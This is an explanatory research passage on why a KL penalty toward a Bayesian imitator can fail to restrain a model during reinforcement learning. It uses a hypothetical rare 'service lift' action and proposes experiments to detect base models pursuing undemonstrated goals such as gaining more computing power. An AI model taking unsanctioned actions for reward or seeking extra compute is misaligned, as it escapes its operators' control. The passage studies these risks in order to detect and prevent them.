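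During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a language model for diverging from the imitator it started as. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty is an unreliable restraint if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which averages over many hypotheses about the human.

The restraint can fail in the case of the courier's service lift. Suppose the operators would never use the lift, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes the lift then has a divergence of $\ln(10^6)$, or about 13.8 nats, from the imitator. If the penalty is one point per nat and taking the lift earns 20 points, reinforcement learning will favour the lift. The divergence from the operators' true policy would be infinite, so no finite reward could offset it. The imitator's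 uncertainty is harmless while it only imitates, because it almost never takes the lift, but training with a reward can make such an unlikely action routine.

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help, which assigns such an action zero probability as long as it gives enough weight to the true policy. Nobody can yet compute that imitator efficiently enough to use it with large models.

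### Looking for unwanted goals in experiments

Tests of GPT-OSS-20B or Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show whether imitation alone produces goals that nobody demonstrated, because both models had further training. The Countdown network was a pure imitator before its second stage of training, but it had the same goal as the programs it imitated, which was to reach the target number in each problem. The cloned maze networks were also pure imitators, but if some of them headed for the top right corner instead of the marked square, a habit explains this as well as an unwanted goal does. None of these experiments was designed to look for a planner pursuing a goal nobody had demonstrated.

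Researchers could test a base model for goals of its own before it goes through reinforcement learning. They would choose an outcome that such a goal might favour, such as more computing power for the model. Then they would write pairs of situations in which human authors have no reason to prefer either of two answers, and swap which answer leads to that outcome. An accurate imitator would pick the answer leading to the outcome about half the time. If the model picked it in 600 of 1,000 independent cases, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, because the expected number is 500 and the standard error is about 16.

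Even that result would not be conclusive, because human writing contains many stories about machines that want power, and a base model that writes like such a machine may only be imitating the people who wrote those stories. To rule this out, researchers could train a model on text without such stories and run the same test. They could also change which answers lead to more computing power, describe the new rule in the model's context and see whether its choices change to match. A model that had only learned to favour certain phrases would keep using them, while one that was planning for the outcome would switch.
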